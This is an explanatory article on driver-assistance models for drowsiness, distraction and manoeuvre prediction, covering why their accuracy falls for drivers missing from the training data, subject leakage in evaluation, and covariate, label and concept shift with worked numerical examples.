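# Driver-assistance models and new drivers: why accuracy falls, and what working across people requires

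## What do driver-assistance systems learn about drivers, and when is a driver "new" to them?

Driver-assistance systems warn the driver or take over part of the driving, with functions such as lane keeping, emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and drowsiness alerts. Some need only a view of the road. Others also need an estimate of the driver's state, intention or style, such as whether the driver is falling asleep, is about to turn, or tends to brake hard. A driver-behaviour model makes these estimates from cabin cameras, body sensors or the vehicle's own signals. Engineers usually build it by machine learning, using recordings of people driving that are each labelled with the answer the model should learn to give.

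Car buyers are rarely among the people recorded to develop these systems. Hasenjäger, Heckmann and Wersing observed in *A Survey of Personalization for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* that most driver models represent an average driver, with fixed parameters that cannot adapt to individuals. Far more people now encounter such models because the European Union requires a distraction warning in every new car (Shu, 2026, *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*).

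### Tasks, sensors and labels

Manoeuvre anticipation is the prediction of a turn or lane change some seconds before it begins. One camera films the driver's face, another films the road, and the car supplies its speed and position. The label is what the driver did next, which the recording shows. Such predictions are useful partly because many lane-departure warnings measure only the distance to the edge of the lane, so they also go off when the driver means to leave it. *Lane Departure Warning Mechanism of Limited False Alarm Rate* treats these false alarms as the main defect to fix.

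Stop-or-go prediction at yellow lights has an equally firm label. Traffic engineers speak of a dilemma zone, the stretch of road where a car is too close to the stop line to stop comfortably and too far away to clear the junction in time. Suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h, the yellow lasts three seconds, and the driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s². Stopping takes about 63 metres, but the car covers only 50 before the red, so between 50 and 63 metres from the line neither choice works (ignoring the width of the junction). A driver willing to brake at 4.5 m/s² can stop in under 48 metres and so has no dilemma zone. *VISTA-DZ* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2026) predicts both the decision and when the driver commits to it, from three seconds of distance, speed and acceleration data recorded before the light changes.

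Drowsiness is harder, because no recording shows it the way a recording shows a turn. There are plenty of sensors. Simple systems look for erratic steering, cameras measure how long the eyes stay shut, and researchers also use brain waves, heart signals, skin conductance and breathing, the four that *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025) lists as common. The trouble is the label, for which every research group has to choose a stand-in:

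- the driver's own rating on the nine-step Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, whose origin *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)* recounts;
- the judgement of observers who watch film of the driver's face, five of them in *Drowsiness Classification in Young Drivers Based on Facial Near-Infrared Images*;
- a cut-off on eye closure, which *Moderate-to-Severe OSA and Objective Drowsiness Are Associated with Driving-Related Accidents* sets at eyes shut for 30% of the time or for two seconds at a stretch;
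- the 60 seconds before a crash in a simulator, the choice in *Early Drowsiness Detection via Second-Order Derivative Analysis of Heart Rate Variability*.

These stand-ins for drowsiness are related but not interchangeable. Observers' ratings correlate with self-ratings, brain waves and driving performance. But in the simulator study that used the eye-closure cut-off, drowsiness measured from the eyes was associated with accidents, while self-rated sleepiness was not. Two models that both "detect drowsiness" may therefore have learned somewhat different things even before they are used with a new driver.

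Distraction detection relies mostly on gaze. This makes it easy to detect a driver looking at a phone or radio, but it can miss cognitive distraction, where the driver's mind is elsewhere, because the eyes may never leave the road. According to *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (2025), a cognitively distracted driver's gaze usually narrows towards the centre of the road, with fewer glances at the mirrors and speedometer. A system that counts only glances at things like phones and radios can therefore rate a preoccupied driver as highly attentive.

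Driving style has the least objective labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *100 Drivers, 2200 km*, had 100 people drive the same car on the same 22-kilometre route in Changchun, China, and logged speed, pedals, steering and braking. They labelled each driver's style by averaging the driver's own rating and that of an expert passenger on a five-step scale of aggressiveness. About half the drivers rated themselves in the middle of the scale for city driving. Other researchers use an algorithm to group similar driving instead of collecting opinions. *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios* (2026) fixes the number of groups at three in advance and names them aggressive, normal and conservative. This method will produce an "aggressive" group from any set of lane changes, however mild the drivers, so the label depends on who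 else is in the dataset.

### From five seconds of video to a prediction

*Robust and Subject-Independent Driving Manoeuvre Anticipation through Domain-Adversarial Recurrent Neural Networks* (Tonutti, Ruffaldi and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that anticipates driving manoeuvres. Its data come largely from Brain4Cars, a public collection of paired cabin and road videos. Each clip covers the five seconds (150 frames) before the wheel touches the lane marking or the car begins to turn.

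Face-tracking software finds 68 points on the driver's face in every frame, along with the angle of the head and the direction of the eyes. The researchers reduced this to 21 numbers. Thirteen describe the head: six for ranges of sideways motion of the face points since the previous frame, four for ranges of the direction of that motion, and three for head angles. The other eight describe the gaze. Three yes-or-no entries record whether there is a lane to the left, a lane to the right and a junction ahead. The researchers filled these in by hand, but a production car would have to work them out from its sensors and maps. They also tried including the car's speed, but dropped it because it made the predictions worse.

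A recurrent neural network reads these numbers frame by frame, keeping a running summary as it goes. At each frame, it outputs five probabilities that add up to one, for a left turn, a right turn, a left lane change, a right lane change and driving straight on. During training, the researchers increase the penalty for a wrong answer towards the end of the clip to encourage early, confident answers.

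The system issues a prediction only when one of the probabilities passes 0.9. In an invented example, the network gives 0.55 to straight on and 0.30 to a left lane change after one second, so the system makes no prediction. The driver then glances twice at the left mirror, and at frame 45 the probability of a left lane change reaches 0.92. The system now predicts a left lane change, 3.5 seconds before the wheel touches the line. If no probability passes 0.9 by the last frame, the system outputs "straight on".

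When an unfamiliar driver's glances leave every probability below 0.9, the system defaults to the same output it gives for a driver who does not intend to turn, and nobody in the car can tell the two cases apart.

### Scores, and the cost of errors

Researchers score such a system by its precision, the share of its alarms that are right, and its recall, the share of real events that it catches. Say the test drives contain 50 left lane changes, and the system predicts 40, of which 30 are right. Precision is 30/40, or 75%. Recall is 30/50, or 60%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

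F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. If a system correctly predicted five of 50 lane changes and made no other predictions, its precision would be 100% and its recall 10%. The ordinary average of these is 55%, but F1 is 18%. In manoeuvre anticipation, "straight on" does not count as an event, so a system gets no credit for predicting it.

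F1 treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, but on the road a miss is worse. If a model classifies a closed eye as open, it misses a sleeping driver, while the opposite error only causes a needless beep. For this reason, *Beyond aggregate scores* (Florez-Zela, 2026), which compares models that classify eyes as open or closed, reports the two error rates separately.

Misses are the more harmful error when they happen. In 2023, about 3,275 people in the United States died in crashes involving distraction and another 633 in crashes involving a drowsy driver, according to official figures cited in *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025). Both causes are hard to establish after a crash, and estimates that allow for this put the combined toll at about 16,000 deaths a year.

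Warnings help less when they come late. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed 46 young drivers dashcam clips and asked them to press a key for the side on which a hazard appeared. The average correct response came 77 milliseconds after the hazard began when a beep sounded half a second beforehand, and 289 milliseconds after when the beep sounded at the onset. At 100 km/h the difference is about six metres of road, although the study measured key presses in a laboratory, not braking. Even a beep that came a tenth of a second late was better than no beep.

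Earlier warnings, however, are based on less evidence. *CaTFormer* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 98.6% on Brain4Cars when the model sees the full five seconds, and 63.7% when it sees only the first second. A designer who wants to warn the driver sooner must accept more misses, more false alarms, or both.

False alarms lead some drivers to stop using the system. Cox and colleagues surveyed 3,475 Subaru owners about a monitoring system that watches the driver's eyes and head with an infrared camera. Of the 1,163 who had recently had a drowsiness alert, 81% said they had at some time received one when they were not drowsy, and 12% said they had received one when about to fall asleep. Among owners who had set up a driver profile, 4% had switched off the monitoring. Of the 133 who explained why, 41% complained of too many alerts, 40% found the system annoying, and 9% said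 it did not work well with glasses.

False alarms were common, but 87% of the owners kept the system on for most or all of their drives. These results probably make the system look better than it is, since only 1.7% of the owners invited completed the survey and more than two thirds of those were over 60. The drivers also judged for themselves which alarms were false, and some of them were surely wrong. Their most frequent complaint about distraction alerts concerned lane changes, where the system stays silent if the indicator is on, so many of these drivers had probably not signalled. The alerts were spread very unevenly, with 29% of users having one to three distraction alerts in the previous 30 days and 28% having ten or more. Behaviour explains some of that difference, but a driver whose face or posture the camera misreads would also be in the second group.

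Many drivers switched off older lane-departure systems. *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reports that such a system was switched on in 51% of cars in an earlier count and 87% eight years later. Carmakers had meanwhile replaced many of the beeps with vibrations and moved the switch from a button into a menu. The journal version, *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2025), reports that the share ranged from 56% to 99% between manufacturers. A gentler alert, or one that is harder to silence, may therefore do as much as better accuracy to keep a warning in use.

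### When a driver counts as new

In machine learning, a domain is a source of data with its own distribution, or pattern of common and rare values. Here a domain is usually one driver, and sometimes one vehicle or one dataset. A driver is new to a model if the model was trained without any of that person's labelled data. A new driver's data may differ from the training data in which inputs are common, which outcomes are common, or which outcome a given input indicates.

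Whether a test shows how well a system works for new drivers depends on how the researchers divide their recordings. In a mixed-driver split, they pool and shuffle everyone's clips before setting some aside for testing, so the same person appears in both the training and test data. Tonutti and colleagues note that studies of manoeuvre anticipation often do this. A held-out-driver test trains on some people and tests on others. Florez-Zela divided one collection of eye images by person, with 26 people for training, six for tuning and five for testing. With few drivers, researchers often leave out one at a time. Wei and colleagues had 20 drivers in their simulator, so they could train on 19, test on the other, and repeat this until they had tested on everyone once. Results from either kind of held-out test are subject-independent, meaning that the test drivers contributed no labelled data to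 training.

Even a driver held out of training may not be entirely new to the system. The yellow-light model of Wei and colleagues makes each prediction using a profile of the driver, which another AI model writes from that person's earlier approaches to yellow lights. The system therefore has information about the held-out driver, although the network was not trained on that driver's data.

At one extreme, the system has no data on the driver, as when someone collects a hire car. *Generalizing ECG-based fatigue detection across fatigue-induction paradigms using deep learning* tests this situation by training heart-signal models on one dataset and running them, without retraining, on 20 people from another. The suitable remedies are domain generalisation methods, which train a model on several domains so that it works on a new one without any data from it.

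Once someone has driven a car for a while, the car can hold unlabelled recordings of them. Tonutti and colleagues suggest that a car could gather these automatically during the first drive. Domain adaptation uses such data, usually unlabelled, to adjust the model to a new domain, in this case the new driver.

Personalisation can change a model's behaviour for one driver when a few labelled examples from that driver exist. Hasenjäger and colleagues describe a cruise control with a learning mode, in which the owner drives by hand for a short session and the system fits its following distance to the gaps the owner kept. No one has to label these examples, because the gaps themselves serve as the labels. Drowsiness is not labelled automatically in this way. After a month, a car's log may hold hundreds of turns and stops, each with its outcome recorded, along with fifteen minutes of drowsy driving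 that nobody has marked.

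## How much accuracy is lost when the driver is new?

Some researchers score one model twice, first on a mixed-driver split and then on held-out drivers. Accuracy usually drops by 10 to 40 percentage points. Some of that drop reflects real differences between people, and the rest arises because the first score was too high.

### One model, two scores

Zhou, Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *SE-Driven Dynamic Convolution for Adaptive EEG-Based Driver Fatigue Detection*, tested a small neural network that detects fatigue from brain waves. They used SEED-VIG, a public set of recordings from 21 people who each drove a simulated car for about two hours on a straight, monotonous motorway. A four-second window counted as fatigued if an eye tracker showed the eyes shut for more than half of it. The researchers first drew 800 windows from all 21 people, with half of the windows fatigued, and set a fifth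 aside for testing. The network's accuracy averaged 97.4% over five runs. They then tested it on each person after training it on the other 20, and its accuracy averaged 85.4%, 11.9 points lower.

The network's error rate rose from one in 38 to one in seven when the driver was new. On new drivers it flagged 150 of 1,050 alert windows as fatigued. An hour of driving has 900 windows, so a car that beeped at every flagged window would beep at an alert new driver about 130 times an hour. A real system would wait for several flagged windows in a row, which helps if the errors are scattered but does much less if the network consistently misreads that driver.

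Zhou and colleagues also tested their network on a second dataset, in which 11 people had to steer a simulated car back whenever it drifted, and slow reactions counted as fatigue. The score fell from 96.5% when the drivers were mixed to 79% when they were new. The mixed test also showed smaller differences between models. On SEED-VIG, the network beat its nearest rival by 0.6 points with mixed drivers and by 2.9 points with new ones.

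Accuracy falls similarly when models recognise facial expressions. In *LDR-Net*, Lu, Chang and colleagues (2026) built a model that recognises expressions in photographs and tested it on KMU-FED, a set of 1,106 near-infrared images of 12 people in real cars, each showing anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise. The model got 99.1% right when the researchers split the images at random, but 86.2% when they tested it on each person in turn after training it on the others. Earlier models had scored 94.7% in 2018 and 98.8% in 2025 on broadly similar random splits. The drop of about thirteen points for new people is roughly three times the four-point gain on random splits since 2018.

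The 86.2% is an average, and accuracy varied widely between people, from 68.6% to 100%. Lu and colleagues attribute most of this spread to the dataset, which has no images of some people for several of the expressions. That may well be part of the reason, but the model was still wrong nearly a third of the time for the person with the lowest score.

*Classification of Drowsiness Levels* (Jeong, Yu and colleagues, 2019) had found the same pattern years earlier. The study recorded the brain waves of ten pilots (not drivers) on a one-hour simulated night flight, during which they rated their own sleepiness. When the pilot was new, the network's accuracy fell from 87% to 76% at telling alert from drowsy, and from 69% to 28% at telling five levels of drowsiness apart, where guessing gives 20%. *Assessment of the Potential of Wrist-Worn Wearable Sensors for Driver Drowsiness Detection* (Kundinger,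 Sofra and Riener, 2020) tried to detect drowsiness from the intervals between heartbeats, measured with wristbands during a 45-minute simulated ride in a self-driving car. The study had usable data from 27 people.

| Study | Year | Task | People | Mixed drivers | New drivers | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 2026 | Fatigue from brain waves (SEED-VIG) | 21 | 97.4% | 85.4% | 11.9 |
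| Zhou and colleagues | 2026 | Fatigue from brain waves (second collection) | 11 | 96.5% | 79% | 17.5 |
| Lu and colleagues | 2026 | Facial expression (KMU-FED) | 12 | 99.1% | 86.2% | 12.9 |
| Kundinger and colleagues | 2020 | Drowsiness from a wristband, nearest-neighbour model | 27 | 92.1% | 55.4% | 36.7 |
| Kundinger and colleagues | 2020 | Drowsiness from a wristband, one-rule model | 27 | 77.6% | 73.4% | 4.2 |
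| Jeong and colleagues | 2019 | Alert or drowsy, from brain waves | 10 pilots | 87% | 76% | 11 |
| Jeong and colleagues | 2019 | Five levels of drowsiness, from brain waves | 10 pilots | 69% | 28% | 41 |

The wristband study appears twice because its conclusions compare 92.1% accuracy on familiar drivers with 73.4% on new ones, but the two figures come from different models. The 92.1% came from a nearest-neighbour model, which scored 55.4% on new drivers. The 73.4% came from a decision stump, a model with a single rule of the form "if this number is above that threshold, answer drowsy".

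The stump lost little accuracy on new drivers, but a device that never gave a warning would have been right at least as often, because about 79% of the wristband windows were labelled "not drowsy". The stump did find some of the drowsy windows in new drivers, and its F1 of 0.65 on them was the best of the nine models in the study. The nearest-neighbour model's F1 on drowsy windows fell from 0.83 to 0.12 when the drivers were new.

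Kundinger and colleagues ran all nine models on default settings, and some results are odd enough to make the individual figures somewhat suspect. One model scored 29% with mixed drivers, worse than a coin toss, and 66% with new ones. But the three models that had reached 90% or more with mixed drivers all fell to between 55% and 63% with new ones. A better sensor did not prevent the drop. With a medical-grade heart monitor taped to the chest, the nearest-neighbour model still fell from 97.3% to 65.7%.

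### How a model comes to know its test drivers

One model lost 37 points and another lost four, on the same people and the same data, because of how the researchers prepared the recordings. This is a clear case of subject leakage, where a model's score is inflated because it can recognise test drivers from its training data.

Each data point in the wristband study summarises five minutes of heartbeats, and a new one starts every two seconds. Consecutive points therefore share 298 of their 300 seconds and are nearly identical. For the mixed-driver test, the researchers shuffled all the points, divided them into ten parts, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth. Nearly every test point has a near-copy in the training data, because the chance that both its immediate neighbours were also put in the test part is only about one in a hundred.

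A nearest-neighbour model finds the most similar point in its training data and copies that point's label. The raters gave one label to each five-minute stretch of the ride, and the most similar point usually comes from the same stretch, so the copied label is almost always right even if the model has learned nothing about drowsiness. When the researchers remove the driver from the training data, the model has to copy a label from another driver's heartbeat data. The decision stump cannot store examples, so its accuracy depended little on having data from the same driver.

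At 30 frames a second, consecutive video frames of a driver's face are also nearly identical, so a random split of frames will put near-copies of the same image in both the training and test sets.

Even without near-copies, a model can often distinguish between people. In the wristband study's mixed-driver test, the procedure for picking the most useful measurements always chose average heart rate and average interval between beats. Both change with drowsiness, but they also differ from person to person, whether drowsy or not.

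Brain waves are even more specific to the person. Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, measured this in several collections of recordings, none of them made during driving. In one collection, 15 people each attended four recording sessions over 199 days. Differences between people accounted for 70% of the variation in the strength of their brain rhythms, and differences between sessions accounted for 2.4%. A classifier trained to recognize the 15 people from the first day's recordings identified the right person 75% of the time on the last day, compared with 7% for guessing.

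Recognising the driver helps a drowsiness detector predict the label when some drivers are drowsy more often than others. In the wristband study, only 14 of the 30 people recorded ever closed their eyes for a second or longer. If a test had ten drivers, five drowsy for nearly the whole drive and five for hardly any of it, a model that could tell the ten faces apart could be right almost every time without having learned what a tired face looks like. Recognising those ten faces would not help it tell whether an eleventh driver was drowsy.

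Ugail and colleagues took this to its limit with recordings from 63 people, 33 of whom had major depression. It is a study of diagnosis and has nothing to do with driving, but the mechanism carries over. They trained a classifier only to say which person a two-second segment of brain waves came from, and never showed it a diagnosis. Afterwards they looked up the diagnosis of each person it had named. This separated patients from healthy people perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, so 0.5 is guessing.)

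They also trained an ordinary classifier on the diagnoses. It scored 0.9996 when segments from the same person could appear in both the training and test data, and 0.939 when they could not. So the recordings did contain a real sign of depression, but the mixed split made the classifier look almost infallible. Repeating the experiment ten times would not have revealed the problem, because the standard deviation between repeats was only 0.0004 with the mixed split, compared with 0.045 when people were kept apart. A very steady score near 100% is a reason to check how the researchers divided the data.

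A person's diagnosis stays the same, but a driver is sometimes drowsy and sometimes not, so a model cannot tell whether a driver is drowsy from identity alone. In the study by Zhou and colleagues described above, each of the 21 people contributed equal numbers of fatigued and alert windows, so knowing who was driving did not help predict the label. The windows did not overlap either, yet the score still fell by 11.9 points on new drivers.

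Two explanations remain for that fall. Windows from the same few minutes of one drive resemble each other even if they share no data, so the network may still be copying some answers from similar training windows. It may also have learned how each person's brain waves change with fatigue, which is useful for a driver who has supplied labelled data. For that driver the mixed-driver score is merely optimistic, but it is misleading when quoted for a driver who has supplied no labelled data.

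### When the same drive is on both sides

Driver identification, the task of naming the person at the wheel from the way they drive, can be used to study near-copies on their own. A model can only identify drivers in its training data, so no driver can be held out, and anything that inflates the score must come from the drive.

Musgrove, Powers and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPEST*, used data from 45 truck drivers who each drove the same truck once over the same route for 40 to 60 minutes. They trained a model to identify the driver from one minute of steering, braking, acceleration and heart rate data, after removing signals that would give away the drive itself, such as GPS coordinates and the temperature of the exhaust system. When they split the minutes at random between training and testing, the model identified the right driver 99.99% of the time. When they trained it on the first 80%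 of each drive and tested it on the rest, accuracy was 91.2%.

In a second dataset, ten people had each driven a Kia Soul on four separate drives. With a random split, the score was again 99.99%. With one whole drive held out, it was between 41% and 66%, depending on the drive. Guessing gives about 10%, so the model had learned something about the people, but much of what it used to reach 99.99% was specific to individual drives.

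Random splits also made good and bad models look nearly the same. An older method that Musgrove and colleagues tested on the truck drivers scored 99.9% on the random split, a tenth of a point below their own model. On the last fifth of each drive, the older method scored 33% and their model scored 91%.

### Four drivers, one left out at a time

Scores on new drivers can be worryingly low, as *A Subject-Independent Temporal Framework for Behavioural Eye-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection* (Ajayi, Kurien and colleagues, September 2026) shows. The study used 65,929 video frames of four drivers from a well-known drowsiness collection and left out one driver at a time.

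The researchers gave their models only four measurements per frame: the ratio of the eye's opening to its width, the average of that ratio over five frames, the ratio's change since the last frame, and whether the ratio has fallen below a cut-off that counts as closed. The models received these for the last 10, 20 or 30 frames, which is at most a second of driving.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, had the best average accuracy, at 57.6%. It makes its prediction from a weighted sum of the inputs. A system that always predicted "drowsy" would have averaged 53.0%.

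Recurrent networks averaged between 50.2% and 56.9%, below logistic regression at every window length. With only three people to learn from, a more flexible model can more easily pick up habits specific to them. Ajayi and colleagues also point out that four numbers per frame give a recurrent network little information, so the result reflects this small setting more than recurrent networks in general.

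The researchers looked more closely at a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, because it was best at finding the drowsy frames. Its accuracy was between 53.8% and 56.4% for all four drivers, but its errors differed from driver to driver. For one driver it caught 94% of the drowsy windows, but more than half of its alarms were false. For another it caught 56% of them. Its accuracy was 5 and 14 percentage points higher than always answering "drowsy" for two of the drivers, and about 4 points lower for the other two. Across all four drivers, it labeled 55% of the alert windows drowsy.

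Ajayi and colleagues report no mixed-driver score, so their study can't show how much accuracy was lost because the driver was new. They mention a video model that reached 96.2% on the same collection, about 40 points higher than their own model, without keeping the drivers in the training and test data separate. But that model used the whole picture, including head movements, while theirs used only four numbers about the eyes. The difference in how the data was split and the poorer input each explain part of the gap, but these two results can't show how much.

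### How much of the loss comes from the person

In these tests, each new driver also means a new drive. The data come from a different day, with the sensors placed slightly differently, and these differences may reduce accuracy as much as the change of person does. Ajayi and colleagues cite a fatigue detector, based on brain waves and eye tracking, whose tests separated the two effects. It scored 99.9% within a session, 88.7% on a different session and 78.2% on different people. By that count, about half of the 22-point loss would have occurred with a familiar driver on another day. This is only one model, but the identification results from the Kia drives are consistent with it.

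Leaving a driver out also reduces the training data, which by itself would lower accuracy. This is not a serious concern for most of these studies. In the expression study, the random split left 90% of the images for training, and leaving out one of the 12 people left about 92% on average. On SEED-VIG, the runs on new drivers had about 2,000 windows to train on, while the mixed-driver runs had only 640. The concern is more serious with four drivers, because leaving one out removes between 10% and 33% of the frames and a quarter of the people.

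It is harder to separate the effect of an unusual new driver from the effect of training the model on too few people. Someone who resembles none of 11 others may resemble quite a few among 5,000. A carmaker with recordings of 5,000 drivers would presumably lose less accuracy than the studies above did, but those studies don't show how much less, because none of them trained on more than 26 people before testing a new one.

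The averages are also uncertain because the studies are small. Given how much the 12 people in the expression study differed, the true average accuracy for new drivers could plausibly lie between about 80% and 93%, which puts the loss between 6 and 19 points. Scores also varied among the 20 drivers in the yellow-light study by Wei and colleagues. The participants are not a random sample of drivers either. Kundinger and colleagues recruited only healthy people aged 20 to 25 or 65 to 70. The analysis of the second brain-wave collection by Zhou and colleagues left out 16 of the 27 people because they had not produced enough windows of both kinds, so the 11 who remained are the ones who became clearly tired.

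The researchers mostly induced the drowsiness themselves. They made the simulated roads dull on purpose. The wristband participants had gone without caffeine for five hours and could not listen to the radio or use a phone. The car drove itself and never asked them to take over. The expressions in KMU-FED must have been largely posed, since the collection has six emotions from 12 people at the wheel.

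The loss measured with simulated driving or acted drowsiness could be smaller or larger than the loss on the road. Conditions that are the same for everyone remove many of the differences a model would meet in ordinary cars, and Kundinger and colleagues note that their simulator had none of the vibration of a real road. The loss on the road may therefore be larger. But people who are acting tired, or dozing in a smooth simulator, may show drowsiness in more individual ways than people fighting sleep at the wheel, in which case the loss on the road may be smaller. Only recordings from real driving can settle this, and they are the hardest to label.

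### The scores above 90% on Brain4Cars

Manoeuvre anticipation has some of the highest published scores. On Brain4Cars, CaTFormer reaches an F1 of 98.6%, and FedPRM, another recent model, scores above 90%. These scores apply to new drivers only if the researchers kept the test drivers out of the training data, and Tonutti and colleagues note that studies in this field often do not.

Their own 2019 model had an F1 of 91% when the same drivers appeared in the training and test data, but 58% when they held the test drivers out of training. A score above 90% on a mixed-driver split therefore does not show that a model can handle a new driver.

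The newer models may well do better with new drivers than the 2019 one. But a mixed-driver score is a poor guide to how well a model will do with them, as it was for the two identification models that scored 99.9% and 99.99%. Such scores have also misled people before. When Musgrove and colleagues rebuilt the older of those two methods and repeated its original test on the Kia data, they got 81.5%, almost exactly the published figure. When they held out whole drives for testing and removed the signals that revealed which drive the data came from, the score dropped to about 25%.

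The 98.6% is best read as a score for drivers the model already knows, unless a result on held-out drivers is reported with it. Tonutti and colleagues held out drivers on largely the same clips, so anyone who reports a score on Brain4Cars could run this test.

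## Why does a model that fits other drivers misread a new one?

A driver-behaviour model learns which sensor readings go with which outcomes in its training drivers, then applies those links to everyone. It misreads a new driver when that person's readings or habits differ from those of the training drivers. Statisticians distinguish several kinds of difference because a remedy for one may not help with another, or may make it worse.

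Here x is a sensor reading, such as a head angle, and y is the outcome the model should predict, such as a lane change. P(x) is the probability of each reading, P(y) is the probability of each outcome, and P(y|x) is the probability of an outcome given a reading.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

In covariate shift, the readings occur in different proportions but mean the same as before:

P_new(x) ≠ P_train(x), while P_new(y|x) = P_train(y|x)

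Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, measured a clear case of a change in P(x) alone, where x is the type of vehicle ahead and y is the gap, although the traffic changed and not the driver. They had 63 people drive on a simulated motorway where each new vehicle had a chance of between 20% and 80% of being an automated truck. From the lowest setting to the highest, the share of following time spent behind a truck rose from 8% to 48%, and the share at gaps below 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. People did not change the gaps they kept behind trucks or behind cars. Short gaps became less common because people left longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars and spent more time behind trucks. A new driver whose commute follows a freight route would cause a similar shift, and a model trained almost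 entirely behind cars would have few examples of following trucks to learn from.

In label shift, the outcomes occur in different proportions, while each outcome still produces the same readings:

P_new(y) ≠ P_train(y), while P_new(x|y) = P_train(x|y)

The share of alarms that are right can depend heavily on how often a driver is fatigued. Zhou, Cheng and Zhang tested their brain-wave network on new drivers with as many fatigued windows as alert ones, and about 86% of its alarms were right. If someone were fatigued in only 2% of windows, and the network still caught 85% of those and wrongly flagged 14% of the rest, only about 11% of its alarms would be right, because alert windows would outnumber fatigued ones by 49 to one.

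In concept shift, the same reading means something different:

P_new(y|x) ≠ P_train(y|x)

*On-road driving impairment following sleep deprivation differs according to age* reports that younger drivers blinked for longer when they had lost sleep, while older drivers did not. A long blink therefore gives a model much better evidence of lost sleep in a 25-year-old than in a 70-year-old.

The definitions overlap. By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) = P(x|y)P(y)/P(x), so a label shift normally changes P(y|x) as well. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) therefore defines each kind partly by what stays fixed. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses "concept shift" only when P(x) has not changed. Few new drivers would meet that condition, because someone who checks the mirror differently also produces different head angles.

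### A detector with a 30-degree threshold

The numbers in this example are invented. A detector predicts a lane change whenever the driver's head turns more than 30 degrees towards the outside mirror. Before a lane change, the training drivers turn their heads towards that mirror by 40 degrees on average, with a standard deviation of 8. Their other glances to that side, at junctions or shop fronts, average 20 degrees with the same standard deviation. The threshold is 1.25 standard deviations below the average mirror check, so the detector catches about 89% of lane changes, but it also wrongly flags about 11% of the other glances. If both kinds of glance are equally common, no other threshold makes fewer mistakes.

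A new driver moves the eyes more and the head less, so every head angle is 20 degrees smaller. Mirror checks now average 20 degrees and other glances average zero. The threshold is 1.25 standard deviations above the average mirror check, so the detector catches about 11% of lane changes. It almost never gives a false alarm, so the driver would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Measuring each head angle from the driver's own average fixes this. The training drivers' glances average 30 degrees, so the old rule in effect checked whether a glance went further than the driver's average. The new driver's average is 10 degrees. With the threshold moved to 10 degrees, the detector again catches 89% of lane changes and reacts to 11% of other glances. The car can set this threshold from an unlabeled record of how far the driver's head usually turns.

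But the correction works only if the record contains the right mixture of glances. If only one glance in ten was a mirror check, perhaps because the car spent the week in city traffic, the driver's average would be 2 degrees. The detector would then catch 99% of lane changes but react to 40% of other glances. The correction fails here because of a label shift, which is a different problem from the one it was meant to solve.

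Rescaling does little for a driver who checks mirrors with the eyes and barely turns the head. Suppose this driver's head angle averages 1 degree during a mirror check and zero otherwise, with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. After rescaling, the detector catches 57% of lane changes and reacts to 43% of other glances, which is only slightly better than chance. Head angle holds almost no information about where this driver is looking, and rescaling can't add any, so the detector needs a view of the eyes.

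Some real systems correct for the individual in a similar way. In *Driver Glance Classification In-the-wild*, Banerjee, Joshi and colleagues (2020) built a network that sorts pictures of a driver's face by which of six regions of the car the driver seems to be looking at. A driver who is shorter or taller than average looks different on camera even when watching the road. To correct for this, they averaged the pictures of each driver looking ahead, ran that average through the network, and subtracted the result from the result for the current picture. They gave the network's final stage both this difference and the uncorrected result. For a new driver, the method still needs a way to identify pictures in which the person is looking ahead.

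*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) gives a way to separate repairable differences from the rest. The ordinary definition of concept shift compares P(y|x) at the same x, which is undefined for a reading that only one group produces. The newer definition first pairs the two groups' readings so that one distribution is moved onto the other with the least total movement, then compares outcomes within each pair. For the driver in the example, this pairing matches 20 degrees with the training drivers' 40. The outcomes then agree almost perfectly, so nearly the whole difference counts as covariate shift. For the driver who moves only the eyes, no pairing makes the outcomes agree.

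### A bound on the error for a new driver

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do in a new domain. For a yes-or-no question, and leaving out a term that shrinks as the recordings grow, it reads:

error on the new driver ≤ error on the training drivers + ½d + λ

The error on the training drivers is the ordinary kind, and more training can usually reduce it.

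The distance d depends only on the readings. Any two rules the model could have learned disagree on some share of the training drivers' readings and some share of the new driver's. Half of d is the largest difference between those two shares over all pairs of rules. In the example, every rule is a threshold. Thresholds of 20 and 90 degrees disagree on any glance between them, which covers 75% of the training drivers' glances and 25% of the new driver's. No pair of thresholds gives a larger difference, so half of d is 49 percentage points, calculated from the unrounded shares.

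Researchers can estimate this kind of distance without labels by training a classifier to tell the two sets of readings apart. The more mistakes it makes, the closer the sets are. Different people's brain waves must be far apart, since the classifier that Ugail and colleagues trained could still recognise people months later.

The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint rule, the single rule with the lowest total error on the training drivers and the new driver. In the example, this rule is a threshold of 20 degrees. It gets about 25% of glances wrong for the training drivers and about 25% for the new driver, and λ is the sum before rounding, 51%. With separate thresholds, the error would be only 11% for each.

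| | Raw head angles | Angles measured from each driver's own average |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the training drivers | 11% | 11% |
| Half the distance, ½d | 49% | 0% |
| Error of the best joint rule, λ | 51% | 21% |
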